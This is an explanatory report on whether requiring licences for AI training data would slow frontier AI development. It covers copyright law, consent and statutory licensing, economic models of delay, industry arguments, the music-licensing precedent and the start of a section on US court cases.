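# Would mandatory licensing of training data slow frontier AI?

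## What mandatory licensing means and how it could affect the pace of AI

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, on enormous collections of text, code and images. Other people made most of that material and usually hold the copyright in it, but developers have mostly used it without asking or paying them. Mandatory licensing means any rule that bars developers from training on copyrighted works without a licence or payment.

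The debate over mandatory licensing is partly about fairness and partly about the pace of AI development. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), some people warn that requiring licences would stifle the technology, because developers could not obtain them for the volume and variety of works they need. Others fear that unlicensed training will erode the creative industries that produce those works.

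### What developers train on

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most data. The model predicts each next token in a text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, feedback and tasks. OpenAI, for instance, trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training makes successful approaches more likely.

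| Material | How developers get it | Main stage of use | Who usually holds the rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Crawlers, programs that download pages automatically | Pretraining | Millions of separate people and firms |
| Books | Purchased copies, licences, pirate libraries | Pretraining | Authors and publishers |
| Code | Public repositories such as GitHub | Both | Programmers, often under open licences |
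| News | Crawlers, and deals with publishers | Pretraining | Publishers |
| Purchased datasets | Contracts with publishers and data brokers | Both | The seller, or owners behind the seller |
| Users' data | Chats and feedback that users let the developer keep | Mostly post-training | Users, under the terms of service |
| Expert-written tasks | Paid specialists | Post-training | Usually the developer, by contract |
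| Synthetic data | Output of AI models | Both | Often nobody, under US law |

The stages are less distinct in practice than the table shows. Apple began pretraining one family of models on bulk web text, then moved to longer, higher-quality and partly licensed material before pretraining ended.

Most training data comes from the web. Common Crawl, a free archive, holds more than 250 billion pages gathered over 17 years, and scraped text made up 82% of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Developers also value books because the text is edited and rich in facts. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a model that Google researchers described in 2022. It was trained on more than 2 billion documents, and only 4 million of them were books, but the books made up about a fifth of the data by size. Developers often describe their sources as "publicly available", which may mean only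 that the material is on the internet. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books inside a well-known public dataset, came from an unauthorised file-sharing site.

For the newest frontier models, outsiders cannot measure what share of the training data a licensing rule would reach. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and regulators have enforced this requirement since August 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5, drawn from Common Crawl, Anthropic's own crawler, licensed and other private datasets, users' chats, synthetic data and physical texts the company had acquired. OpenAI describes a broadly similar mixture for GPT-5.5. But Anthropic gives no proportions, and *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a survey by the AI Accountability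 Lab in Dublin, found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the share from older models and from experiments.

### What copyright covers

Nearly all recent writing on the web is under copyright, because protection is automatic. Under the Berne Convention, a treaty that binds most countries, authors have rights in a work as soon as they create it, without registering it or printing a notice. In the United States and the EU, those rights normally last until seventy years after the author's death. An online restaurant review has much the same protection as a novel. Anyone can use facts, ideas and works old enough to be in the public domain. Some authors, including Wikipedia's contributors, also permit reuse in advance through open licences such as Creative Commons.

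Economists defend copyright by pointing to the cost of producing a work. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, explains that an author has to recover this cost while a copier has almost none, so without legal protection copiers would drive the price towards zero and some works would never appear. But protection also stops some people from reading a work and some later authors from building on it.

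Training involves copying at several points, and the U.S. Copyright Office concludes that these copies infringe unless an exception excuses them. The relevant US exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the work's market. The Office expects some training to qualify as fair use and some not to, depending on which works a developer used, where it got them and what the model outputs. US courts are deciding the question case by case.

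Other countries have text and data mining exceptions, which let people copy works to analyse them by computer. Japan's exception covers AI development if the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in the work and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's requires lawful access to the work. Britain's covers only non-commercial research. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the British government gave up its preference for a broader exception in March 2026.

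The EU's exception lets developers train on a work unless its owner has opted out. Website owners commonly opt out through robots.txt, a small file of instructions to crawlers. This is little help to a novelist whose book is on a pirate site that someone else controls. An opt-out is also not a form of mandatory licensing, because owners who don't object get nothing.

### Two rules under one name

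People who argue about mandatory licensing often have different rules in mind. Under consent licensing, or opt-in, developers must get each owner's permission, and owners may refuse or name their price. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described something like this in a July 2026 speech, which Copyright Agency (2026) reprinted in part, when he called for the "artist's control of the price and value of their work". Under a statutory licence, which American lawyers call a compulsory licence, the law gives everyone permission and sets what they must pay, and owners cannot refuse. Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025) describes an Indian government working paper that proposed such a licence in December 2025.

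Either kind of licensing can run through a collecting society, a body that licenses many owners' works together, collects the fees and shares them out. If owners join by choice, this is still consent licensing, but with fewer negotiations. The catalogue is then incomplete, and Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points to small creators who lack the time or knowledge to sign up. Some European countries use a hybrid called extended collective licensing, in which a society may license every work of a given kind, including non-members' works, unless the owner opts out. The society negotiates the price with users, so the state does not have to set it.

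Suppose a developer wants a 2012 cooking blog post signed with a nickname, a novel still in print, and the archive of a national newspaper.

Under consent licensing, developers would probably leave the blog post out of their training data. Its author may have no objection, but finding her would cost far more than one post could add to a model. Matthew Sag, a law professor, writes in ProMarket that the contribution of any single item is approximately zero and that nobody actively manages the rights in the vast majority of works. The novelist may agree, ask too much or refuse on principle, and if her contract is old, she and her publisher may first have to settle which of them can grant the right. The newspaper is the easiest to deal with, since one company controls a large body of text and has staff who can negotiate, though it can also refuse. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive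 to OpenAI in July 2023.

Under a statutory licence, the developer may train on all three without asking anyone, and it pays the official rate. The novelist who objects gets money but cannot withdraw her book. The newspaper can no longer hold out for a higher fee. The blogger is also entitled to payment, though her share may never reach her. Sag notes that ASCAP, an American collecting society for music, makes no direct deposit below $1 and writes no cheque below $100. A licence permits copying but does not provide access to the work, so unless the law also compels access, the newspaper can still bargain over what it charges for entry through its paywall.

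Lutes's terms "bounded" and "unbounded" are useful for describing the difference between the archive and the blog. A model is bounded if its developer can readily identify the sources of its training data, in which case bargaining should work well with little help from the state. Frontier models are unbounded because they depend on web crawls of material whose owners are too many and too obscure to identify.

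The two sides' preferences may be shifting. When the U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments in 2023, most of those who addressed the matter opposed a statutory licence. Copyright owners wanted to keep control, and technology companies thought they owed nothing. By September 2026, Anthropic was promoting a statutory licence in Australia, according to *AI Training and Copyright Licensing* (Stephens, 2026). Stephens argues for voluntary deals instead, so this account deserves some caution. Australia's government has not chosen a model. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* lists statutory, collective and voluntary licensing as under consideration.

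### What "pace" means

Pace means the date at which AI reaches a given capability, such as repairing a certain kind of software fault without help. Delay is how much later that date falls because of the rule. If T₀(c) is the date for capability c without the rule and T₁(c) is the date with it, then

D(c) = T₁(c) − T₀(c).

If the rule moves a milestone from January 2028 to May 2028, the delay, D, is four months. If the rule makes the milestone come earlier, D is negative.

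Licensing could delay some milestones more than others. A single pause to clear rights in existing works might push back every later milestone by the same few months. A charge that takes part of each year's research budget could slow growth itself, so the delay would lengthen from one milestone to the next. Nobody can observe when a milestone would arrive both with and without licensing, so any figure for delay is an estimate based on something measurable, such as fees as a share of spending or a drop in test scores. Converting a drop in scores into a delay also requires an estimate of how long the developer would need to recover the lost points by other means.

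The effect on pace also depends on whether we measure the leading lab or the whole field. The leading lab's pace is the date when the most advanced developer reaches a given capability, while the field's pace is the date by which developers in general have it. A fixed fee that the richest company could easily afford might keep a start-up out altogether, slowing the field without slowing the leader. A rule in one country could also hold back that country's leading lab while a foreign rival carries on. If the rival was three months behind, the date when any lab in the world first reaches the capability would slip by three months at most, however long the original leader has to wait.

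### Four routes from a rule to a delay

The most obvious way mandatory licensing could slow frontier AI is by leaving developers less money for compute, the chips and electricity used in training. The size of the effect depends on how large the license fees are relative to the compute bill, and on whether developers can raise more capital.

A licensing rule could also leave developers with less data or worse data. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that more data typically improves a model's predictions when other resources are not limited, but it leaves open how much still more data would help and cites research in which quality mattered more than quantity. Cornell researchers trained an image model, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, less than 3% of the number used to train Stable Diffusion 2, and claimed comparable performance. That result is encouraging for image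 models of 2023 but is weak evidence about frontier language models. A closer measure is the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between a model trained on all crawled data and one trained only on data whose owners have not objected. This gap probably understates the effect of consent licensing, which would also remove data whose owners have neither objected nor agreed.

Clearance, which means finding owners, agreeing terms and keeping records, can also delay training, because much of it consists of waiting. Legal doubt causes delay too if a developer holds back a dataset or a whole training run until its lawyers are satisfied. A statutory licence removes the need to bargain with each owner, but somebody still has to set the rate, and the U.S. Copyright Office warns that such proceedings can take years. Legislators would decide whether training must stop in the meantime, and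 they could allow use immediately and require payment later. Consent licensing would therefore affect the pace of AI mostly through lost data and clearance, while a statutory licence would affect it mostly through the money developers have to pay.

Mandatory licensing could also speed up AI by increasing the supply of new works. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, distinguishes existing works from future ones. Payment cannot add to existing works, but it might sustain the production of new ones, and Peukert cites evidence that creators produce less once they learn that AI developers are training on their work. If future models need fresh human writing, requiring payment for it could help some capabilities arrive sooner, though this effect would take years to appear. Payment may not restore every declining source. Peukert also notes that activity on Stack Overflow, where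 programmers answer one another's questions, fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared. Those programmers were unpaid, and royalties would not obviously bring them back.

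## The case that licensing would slow frontier AI

Most people who argue that licensing would slow AI are objecting to a particular government plan. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists the four options the government consulted on: leave the law unchanged, require licensing in all cases, create a broad data mining exception, or create an exception with an opt-out. The White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan in early 2025, and India's government published a proposal that December. Developers and trade bodies responded to all three, and their argument is spread across those responses.

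The strongest argument is that frontier models need a huge volume and variety of text, and nearly all of it is under copyright. This text has many millions of owners, and nobody can find them all, so a developer who needed permission would have to leave most of it out, and the resulting models would be worse. Fees and legal doubt would also take money and time away from research, while rivals under looser rules kept developing their models.

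### From copyrighted text to weaker models

Google (2025) told the British government that its language models learn from sources like blog posts, media transcripts and public forums. Somebody owns the copyright to almost all of this material, but nobody has to record the sale of a copyright and ownership data is unreliable, so Google describes the copyright status of crawled pages as "in most cases unknown". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubts that developers could keep training on massive collections of text if courts rule that this is not fair use.

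Finding the owners would also cost more than most works are worth. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre, argues that even a small negotiating cost would exceed a typical work's share of a model's usefulness. *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* (Slater, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was trained on more than 2 billion images, and that Stability AI, the company that commercialised it, was worth about $1 billion when the model became famous. If the company had given its entire value to the artists, they would have received a single payment of about 50 cents per image. Clearing the rights at $1 an image would have cost about twice what the company was worth. The leading labs are worth far more now, but $1 is very little for tracing an owner and agreeing terms.

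Licensing could weaken models even if, as Google says, "no single piece of content is necessary" for training, because developers decide work by work and the losses add up. A model wouldn't suffer from the loss of one blog post, but if no single post is worth negotiating for, developers might drop them all, which could remove much of the web. The argument therefore depends on how much models lose when a whole class of material disappears. ICLE predicts "less-capable AI models", or models that rely on synthetic data and perform worse as a result, and expects the remaining data to over-represent owners who have licensing departments. It doesn't estimate how much less capable the models would be.

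Collecting societies are the usual answer to the problem of licensing from so many rightsholders, but not all rightsholders belong to one. ICLE also worries that forcing everyone into a single pool could create a monopoly, and Google points out that a society cannot license works it doesn't know about.

### How permission could cost time

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) gives the most specific account of a delay. Developers often adjust and retrain their models. Before each new run, lawyers would have to check whether any owner had newly reserved rights over something in the training data, and the developer would then remove those works and retrain. OpenAI predicts that this would "slow model updates" and might leave Britain with less capable models than other countries.

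OpenAI was objecting to an opt-out, which is milder than mandatory licensing. Consent licensing would require far more work at the start, because developers could no longer treat silence as permission. It might require less rechecking afterwards, since an owner who signs a fixed-term licence usually can't withdraw early. The consultation asked for quantitative information where possible, but OpenAI gave no figure for the cost or the delay.

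Google was much less concerned about opt-outs than about mandatory licensing. It called opt-outs technically feasible and noted that over half of news publishers already block the main AI crawlers through robots.txt. But in its filing to the White House, quoted in EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*, the company said copyright exceptions let developers avoid "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders".

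One reason to expect long negotiations is that economic theory offers no obvious price on which to settle. Google makes this point by quoting a 2024 study in which the Brussels think tank Bruegel made an economic case for weaker copyright around generative AI. Economists often suppose that a firm pays for each input according to what one more unit adds to output. Euler's theorem explains why the sums come out right. If doubling every input x₁, …, xₙ doubles output Y, then

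Y = x₁ · ∂Y/∂x₁ + … + xₙ · ∂Y/∂xₙ,

and the payments use up exactly what the firm produces.

Bruegel objects that data is non-rival, meaning that any number of developers can use the same novel at the same time. If a second data centre and a second team of engineers could make a second model from the same text, doubling the chips and staff would double output with no new writing. By Euler's theorem, paying for chips and staff at the value they add would then use up all the revenue, leaving nothing for authors, although the models could not exist without their work. What authors receive would therefore depend on who bargains harder. This is a good reason to expect haggling, but it doesn't show that the final price would be high, and a government could avoid the haggling by setting the rate itself.

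### Slower AI, or slower AI in one country

OpenAI (2025) made the boldest forecast, in a March submission to the White House. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently released R1, a reasoning model that OpenAI judged at best equal to several American ones. OpenAI wrote that if China's developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also asked the government to make more of its own data available, which it said would be "particularly important" if copyright rules tightened, so it saw government data as at least a partial substitute for copyrighted material.

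Others also wanted the American government to intervene. In a filing it gave to Platformer, Meta asked President Trump to declare by executive order that training is fair use (*America crafts an AI action plan*). Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, urged the government to be "ready to act" if courts ruled against fair use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI* predicts that such a ruling would have a "massive chilling effect" on development and investment.

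Platformer's reporter called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if developers had to pay for data. The reporter disclosed having a partner who works at Anthropic and a podcast at the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI. The objection is partly fair, but OpenAI was describing a loss of access to data, which is more harmful than having to pay for it. OpenAI's forecast fits consent licensing much better than a statutory licence.

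Google's forecast to Britain was milder. It said licensing and transparency mandates "may impede technological progress in some areas" but would not stop the rest of the world from advancing AI. Britain would fall behind, it argued, and even a short wait for new models could hurt productivity there, because major breakthroughs were arriving every six to twelve months. Google was still making a version of this argument in 2026. Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026), from a plainly unsympathetic music-industry publication, reports that Google's UK policy head, Katie O'Donovan, said companies that want to train a model have to go to another jurisdiction.

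Close foreign rivals make licensing look worse to a government that wants its own companies to lead, but they also limit how much a national rule can delay frontier AI worldwide.

OpenAI told Britain that a licensing rule would favour the largest technology firms, which already hold huge stores of data and can afford to license more. It placed itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer. If OpenAI is right, licensing would slow the field as a whole more than it would slow the richest companies.

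### If owners cannot refuse

India's proposal is the best test of how far the argument holds under a statutory licence. India's industry department, DPIIT, reports in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) that most of the technology companies and groups it consulted wanted a blanket exception for text and data mining. Its committee instead proposed a compulsory licence, under which developers would pay a share of their global revenue and a central body would pass the money on.

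Much of the argument that licensing would slow frontier AI fails under a plan that lets developers train on copyrighted text without permission and has a central body trace the owners. Even CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies that opposes the plan, agrees that broad legal access to training data serves the public and that licensing at this scale is hard to run in other ways.

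The remaining objections are mostly about money. CCIA objects that developers would face audits and paperwork, that the plan would charge them for models they had already trained, and that these back payments could delay future products. Nasscom, an Indian industry body whose members include Google and Microsoft, sat on the committee and dissented, calling the fee a tax on innovation. It proposed instead an exception with a machine-readable opt-out for public pages and contract terms for everything else. Researchers from the Takshashila Institution quote this proposal with approval in the Deccan Herald. The committee rejected it because small creators may lack the means to enforce an opt-out.

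Developers might still choose to leave out some data. CCIA warns that companies might exclude Indian material to escape a charge on their worldwide revenue, which would produce "de-Indianized" models. The Takshashila researchers expect the same, and think that some developers would leave the Indian market. Either response would make AI worse for Indians, but would not slow frontier AI much unless many countries with a lot of valuable text adopted similar rules.

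CCIA's most serious point, as far as pace is concerned, is that other countries might copy the charge. OpenAI's White House filing gives a rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A developer that loses some resources therefore reaches each level of capability later, when its budget has grown enough to make up the difference. If levies take a fixed fraction f of the resources, and resources grow by a factor g each year, the delay in years is

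D = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g.

If resources triple every year and a levy of 1% of revenue cuts them by 1%, the delay is about three days. If twenty countries each charge 1% of the same global revenue, and resources fall by 20%, the delay is nearly two and a half months. These rates are invented, and the formula assumes that growth continues as before, which might not happen if the levies deterred investors.

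### Slowing AI on purpose

Some people who worry about AI risk also predict that licensing would slow AI, and they welcome the slowdown. *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, a forum discussion from the time of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, opens with the argument that rapid gains in capability leave less time for safety research. The writer expects a licensing requirement to "severely reduce the available data" and so make models less capable, and suggests funding artists' lawsuits against OpenAI, much as the investor Peter Thiel funded lawsuits against the website Gawker.

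Campaigners who later took up the idea argued that courts can enforce existing copyright law now, while new AI laws take years. They could also point out that groups with different motives often work together. An environmental group that wants to stop a coal plant will support neighbours who are suing over the view, because the lawsuit delays the plant and raises its costs even though the neighbours don't care about carbon.

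The weakness of such alliances is that artists and safety advocates want different outcomes. If AI companies agreed to pay royalties, many artists would be satisfied, but the AI would be as risky as before. Some safety advocates also fear that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic lab staff.

A deeper objection is that the copyright status of training data is unrelated to how dangerous the data is. Consent licensing would remove a novel whose author refused but keep a library of virology papers whose publisher agreed to sell. A statutory licence would keep both. One person replying in *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* wrote, "If you want to ban or monopolize such models, push for that directly." Another warned that licensing would help giant companies and places with little respect for law. Slater, who used to work on information policy at Google, similarly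 argues that a company that can profitably replace illustrators with a model will do so whether or not the developer licensed the training data.

Licensing might also steer research towards riskier systems. One commenter thought models that merely predict text were "a lot more benign" than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Those agents need much less copyrighted material, so making text scarce could push developers towards them. Another commenter expected the two methods to merge, as they since have in reasoning models, so today the push would be towards more reinforcement learning inside the same labs.

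A commenter in *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines*, a similar discussion about AI that can match people across most tasks, goes further and guesses that copyright suits speed up progress very slightly by making simulated data a higher priority. The commenter compares AlphaGo, a Go program that first studied human games, with its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself. The comparison is suggestive, but most writing has no equivalent of Go's clear winner.

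### The facts in dispute

Those who fear a slowdown and those who want one rely on much the same factual claims:

1. Works whose owners would refuse, or whom nobody can find, make up a large share of the data that gives frontier models their abilities.
2. Clearing those works would cost developers more than they are worth, or take many months, even with the help of collecting societies.
3. Models trained without them would be noticeably less capable, and developers could not soon make up the loss with purchased data, synthetic data or more compute.
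4. Fees, record-keeping and legal doubt would consume a substantial part of the leading labs' money or time. The case against a statutory licence rests mainly on this.
5. The rule would bind the developers at the front, and no unbound rival would be close behind. This applies only to a delay for the whole world. A country that fears falling behind has to believe nearly the reverse, that capable rivals would remain free to train as they like.

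## The case that licensing would not slow frontier AI

Most people who say licensing would not slow AI own copyrights or work for people who do. They argue that labs that spend tens of billions of dollars on compute can afford to pay for data too. They also argue that paying is feasible, because developers already buy licences from publishers and record companies. Finally, they say licensed material is often better than scraped material because it arrives clean, documented and up to date.

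The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents over 2 million individual creators and more than 15,000 organisations, told the White House's science office that chips and cloud infrastructure are "part of the cost of doing business in a free market", and that licences are another such cost. The group defends consent licensing, in which owners keep the right to decide whether and how to license their work. It acknowledged in a 2024 article, *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential*, that getting permission "may be a speed bump for AI companies".

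### What developers can afford

RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) addresses whether licensing would hold AI back. RIAA, the trade body for American record companies, filed the brief with seven other music groups to support publishers who are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The groups said Anthropic, which was then raising money at a valuation of $380 billion, "indisputably has the means" to pay. They also quoted Vince Chhabria, a federal judge, who had written in an earlier case that AI companies would have to stop training on copyrighted works only if they were unwilling to pay for the right. Chhabria nevertheless ruled in that case that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him.

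Anthropic's high valuation shows that it could pay for licenses, but not that its research would be unaffected. If a lab's resources triple every year, as in the earlier example, losing 10% of them to fees would set it back by about five weeks, unless investors made up the difference. So this argument holds only if the fees are small as well as affordable.

Two economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon give a reason to expect moderate fees. Padilla and Prasad, in *Demystifying licensing debates*, compare training data with the patents in mobile phones. A phone that uses the 5G standard needs every patented technology in it, so the maker cannot walk away from any one owner. Suppose n owners each set a price for their own patent, and sales equal 1 − P, where P is the total of all the prices. An owner who charges p earns p(1 − P), and earns most when p = 1 − P. Adding up the n prices gives

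P = n(1 − P), so P = n/(n + 1).

A single company that owned all the patents would charge 1/2. Nine separate owners would charge 9/10 in total, and sales would fall from 1/2 to 1/10. Economists call this royalty stacking, and it hurts the owners as well as the buyers.

Padilla and Prasad argue that no owner could charge very much for training data, because no archive is essential and the archives compete. A developer that dislikes one newspaper's price can go to another, since "neither has a monopoly on the patterns" that a model needs to learn. Meta has used much the same fact to argue against licensing. In comments that the Copyright Alliance quotes, it told the U.S. Copyright Office that finding millions of owners would bring very little benefit, because any one work matters so little that a fair royalty would be tiny.

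This is convincing for one newspaper against another, but less so for the whole web. Padilla and Prasad expect the two sides to agree on a sensible price if transaction costs are limited. They describe the worry about those costs as one of "thousands of separate negotiations", but a web crawl involves millions of owners. They expect small owners to join collectives by choice, which doesn't help with owners who never hear of one. They also concede that it is hard to determine how much value content adds to a model, and they disclose that they represent clients with an interest in the question.

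By a "mandatory licence" they mean a statutory licence, which owners cannot refuse. They oppose it because they think it would weaken owners' position against companies that already have strong bargaining power, and they expect it to lower fees. If they are right, the scheme they oppose would take less money from AI research than the one they prefer.

### What the existing deals prove

In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) calls it a misconception that the market for training data is hypothetical. Kupferschmid runs the Copyright Alliance, which in October 2026 told the New York court hearing the authors' and newspapers' case against OpenAI that "robust licensing markets" exist.

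Supporters of this view can point to many existing deals. OpenAI has agreements with Vox Media, Time and The Atlantic, and Amazon has one with the New York Times. In a brief quoted by MediaPost, publishers supporting the music companies against Anthropic list Microsoft, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral among the other licensees. All three major record companies have licensed music to KLAY, a start-up that promises to train only on licensed music. In Britain, the Publishers Association expected the number of publishers active in the AI licensing market to nearly double during 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

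Both sides have a legal reason to exaggerate when they describe how practical licensing is. Harm to a work's market counts against fair use, so owners gain in court if a licensing market exists, and developers gain if one cannot exist. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that outsiders have filed 56 briefs in the OpenAI case. The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined one for the plaintiffs. Hollywood's Creative Artists Agency co-signed another, which argued that training licences are workable while claiming to take no side.

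AI companies are on both sides too. *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that serves authors, reports that a group of AI start-ups supported the authors and publishers, while the image and video companies Midjourney and Runway supported OpenAI. Kupferschmid suggests that a start-up might want everyone to pay because rivals that train for free can undercut firms such as Bria and Moonvalley, which have struck deals with copyright owners.

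The deals show that a developer can license a large catalogue, but they are much weaker evidence that it could license everything it now uses. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither party, Sag (2026) argues that licences which grant access or avoid litigation don't establish a broader market. A developer may be paying a newspaper to get past its paywall or to avoid a lawsuit. One of Sag's headings is "Content licensing at internet scale is impossible."

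The Copyright Alliance wrote in 2024 that licensing every copyrighted item scraped from the internet "may not be practical", but added that owners weren't asking for that. Under a strict consent rule, though, a developer has to license an item or leave it out. RIAA accepts this, saying that Anthropic could "forgo copying the works it cannot or will not license" and that industrial progress would not slow. That is easy to believe for lyrics, but extending it to forums and personal blogs assumes that frontier models can do without most of the web or replace it. The existing licensing deals can't support that assumption, because the developers who signed them went on using the web as well.

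Models built entirely with permission are more direct evidence. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by Ed Newton-Rex, certifies generative models that use no copyrighted work without a licence and rejects any that rely on fair use. Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* counted nine certified companies at an early stage, including Bria, which makes images. Many of the others work in music or audio. The first large language model to qualify was 273 Ventures' KL3M, according to Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*.

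None of these is a frontier model. They show that a company can build a useful product from works it has permission to use, particularly in a field where a few sellers hold large catalogues. The certificate also accepts works under permissive open licences, so a certified developer may have paid very little for its training data.

### Whether licensed data is better

Kupferschmid says that licences give developers "high-quality, reliable, professionally produced content", while scraping gives them material that is "inconsistent, unverified, and legally risky". Kaufman (2025), in *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*, also argues that high-quality copyrighted works improve AI's results. Kaufman works for the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences.

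Licensed data has some practical advantages for developers. A publisher's files usually come with metadata, such as author, date and subject, which a developer would otherwise have to guess. With reliable dates, the developer can discard an outdated medical guideline and keep the current one. A publisher can also agree to supply new articles as they appear, or an archive that no crawler can reach. And a licence removes the risk of a lawsuit over that material, which might otherwise delay a training run.

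Kupferschmid does not measure the benefit, though. If licensed data is worth its price, developers will buy it without any law, as they often do now. A mandate would affect only works that they would otherwise have used for free, and paying for a novel does not change its text. Better data could offset some of the cost of licensing, but a mandate would speed up AI overall only if developers have mistakenly been buying too little licensed data.

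The Copyright Alliance also makes a bolder claim, that undermining licensing would be "the real hindrance to AI innovation." It argues that unpaid creators would create less, so future models would have to train mostly on other models' output and would get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Padilla and Prasad make the milder point that payments today give creators an incentive to produce what developers will need later. Someone could accept all three main arguments and still doubt this one, which depends on how creators respond over many years.

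### What happened after Napster

Copyright owners say they have heard these warnings before. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) compares the AI companies' rhetoric with that of Napster and Grokster, two file-sharing services that let people copy music without paying. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) says that photocopying and digital music both prompted calls to bypass copyright, and that both ended in licensing.

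Digital music survived the move to licensing. Napster appeared in 1999 and shut down in 2001 after record companies sued. Apple opened its licensed music store in 2003, and Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011. Streaming services now hold licences for tens of millions of recordings.

Licensing may have delayed convenient online music. Napster's users could find almost any song in 1999, and no licensed service was as convenient for most of the next decade. Slow connections and the lack of smartphones explain part of the gap, but so does copyright owners' reluctance to license. Music is therefore good evidence that an industry can survive licensing, though not that it can adapt quickly.

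Some of what made music licensing work, including standard contracts and collecting societies, would carry over to AI. An AI developer might even find it easier than a streaming service to do without the work of an owner who refuses to license. Spotify had no Beatles songs until 2015, and no other music could replace them, but a model that has never seen the Beatles' lyrics can still learn English from other people's lyrics.

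But a handful of companies control most popular recordings, and no such group controls the web's text. Songs are also easy to count. A typical streaming service sets aside a pool of money R and pays the owner of song i according to its share of plays:

payment to i = R × (plays of i ÷ all plays).

A document in a training set has no plays. One could try to measure its contribution by training the model twice, with the document and without it, and comparing the scores:

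v(i) = U(D) − U(D without i),

where D is the training set and U is the model's score. This takes an extra training run for every document, and the answers can be absurd. If two newspapers report the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so each is worth zero, although removing both would lose the fact. A fairer measure, the Shapley value, averages a document's contribution over every combination of the others. Ten documents already have 1,024 combinations, and each would need its own model. Sag cites a 2026 paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on the kind of model behind many image generators, with the title "Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable".

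Without a good measure, it is hard to divide the money fairly, but training needn't wait for one. Owners and developers can agree on a flat sum, as Reddit and Google did, or on a rate per word. The music industry has never divided its royalties perfectly either. In 2021 streaming services handed about $424 million to the Mechanical Licensing Collective, an American collecting society, because they had counted the plays but could not match them to the songwriters.

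YouTube's Content ID looks like a more promising model because it handles claims automatically. Owners give YouTube reference copies of their works, and the system turns each copy into a digital fingerprint and compares it with every new upload. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, collects the advertising money for the owner or tracks the audience, as the owner has chosen. A developer could run a similar search over its training data, which contains copies of the works. The search would identify whose works are there, but it would miss owners who had never registered and would not show how much each work contributed.

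Content ID also lets people upload first and settle with the owner afterwards. YouTube can take a video down in moments if the owner objects, but a developer cannot cleanly remove one novel from a trained model and might have to retrain the model. A system like Content ID would therefore suit a statutory licence far better than a rule requiring consent before training.

### The facts the case depends on

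1. Fees would be small beside what the leading labs spend on compute, or investors would cover them without cutting research.
2. Developers could find the owners of most of the valuable material and agree terms with them, directly or through collecting societies, in months rather than years.
3. Frontier models could do without the works that nobody manages to license, or developers could replace them. Under a statutory licence, the case needs neither this claim nor the one about finding owners before training.
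4. Licensed data is enough of an improvement on scraped data to make up for part of the cost.
5. Owners would accept a rough way of sharing out the money, so that training would not have to wait for a way to measure each work's contribution.

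## What courts already require, and whether lawsuits have slowed anyone

How much a licensing law would delay AI depends partly on what the courts would have required anyway. A new law would change little if US judges decide that training needs a licence, but a great deal if they decide that it is fair use. So far they have ruled on particular companies and works, and their reasoning conflicts. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and an appeals court's decision binds only the trial courts in its own region.

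### Bought books and pirated books

Three writers, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books to build its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It had also spent millions of dollars on printed books, many second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

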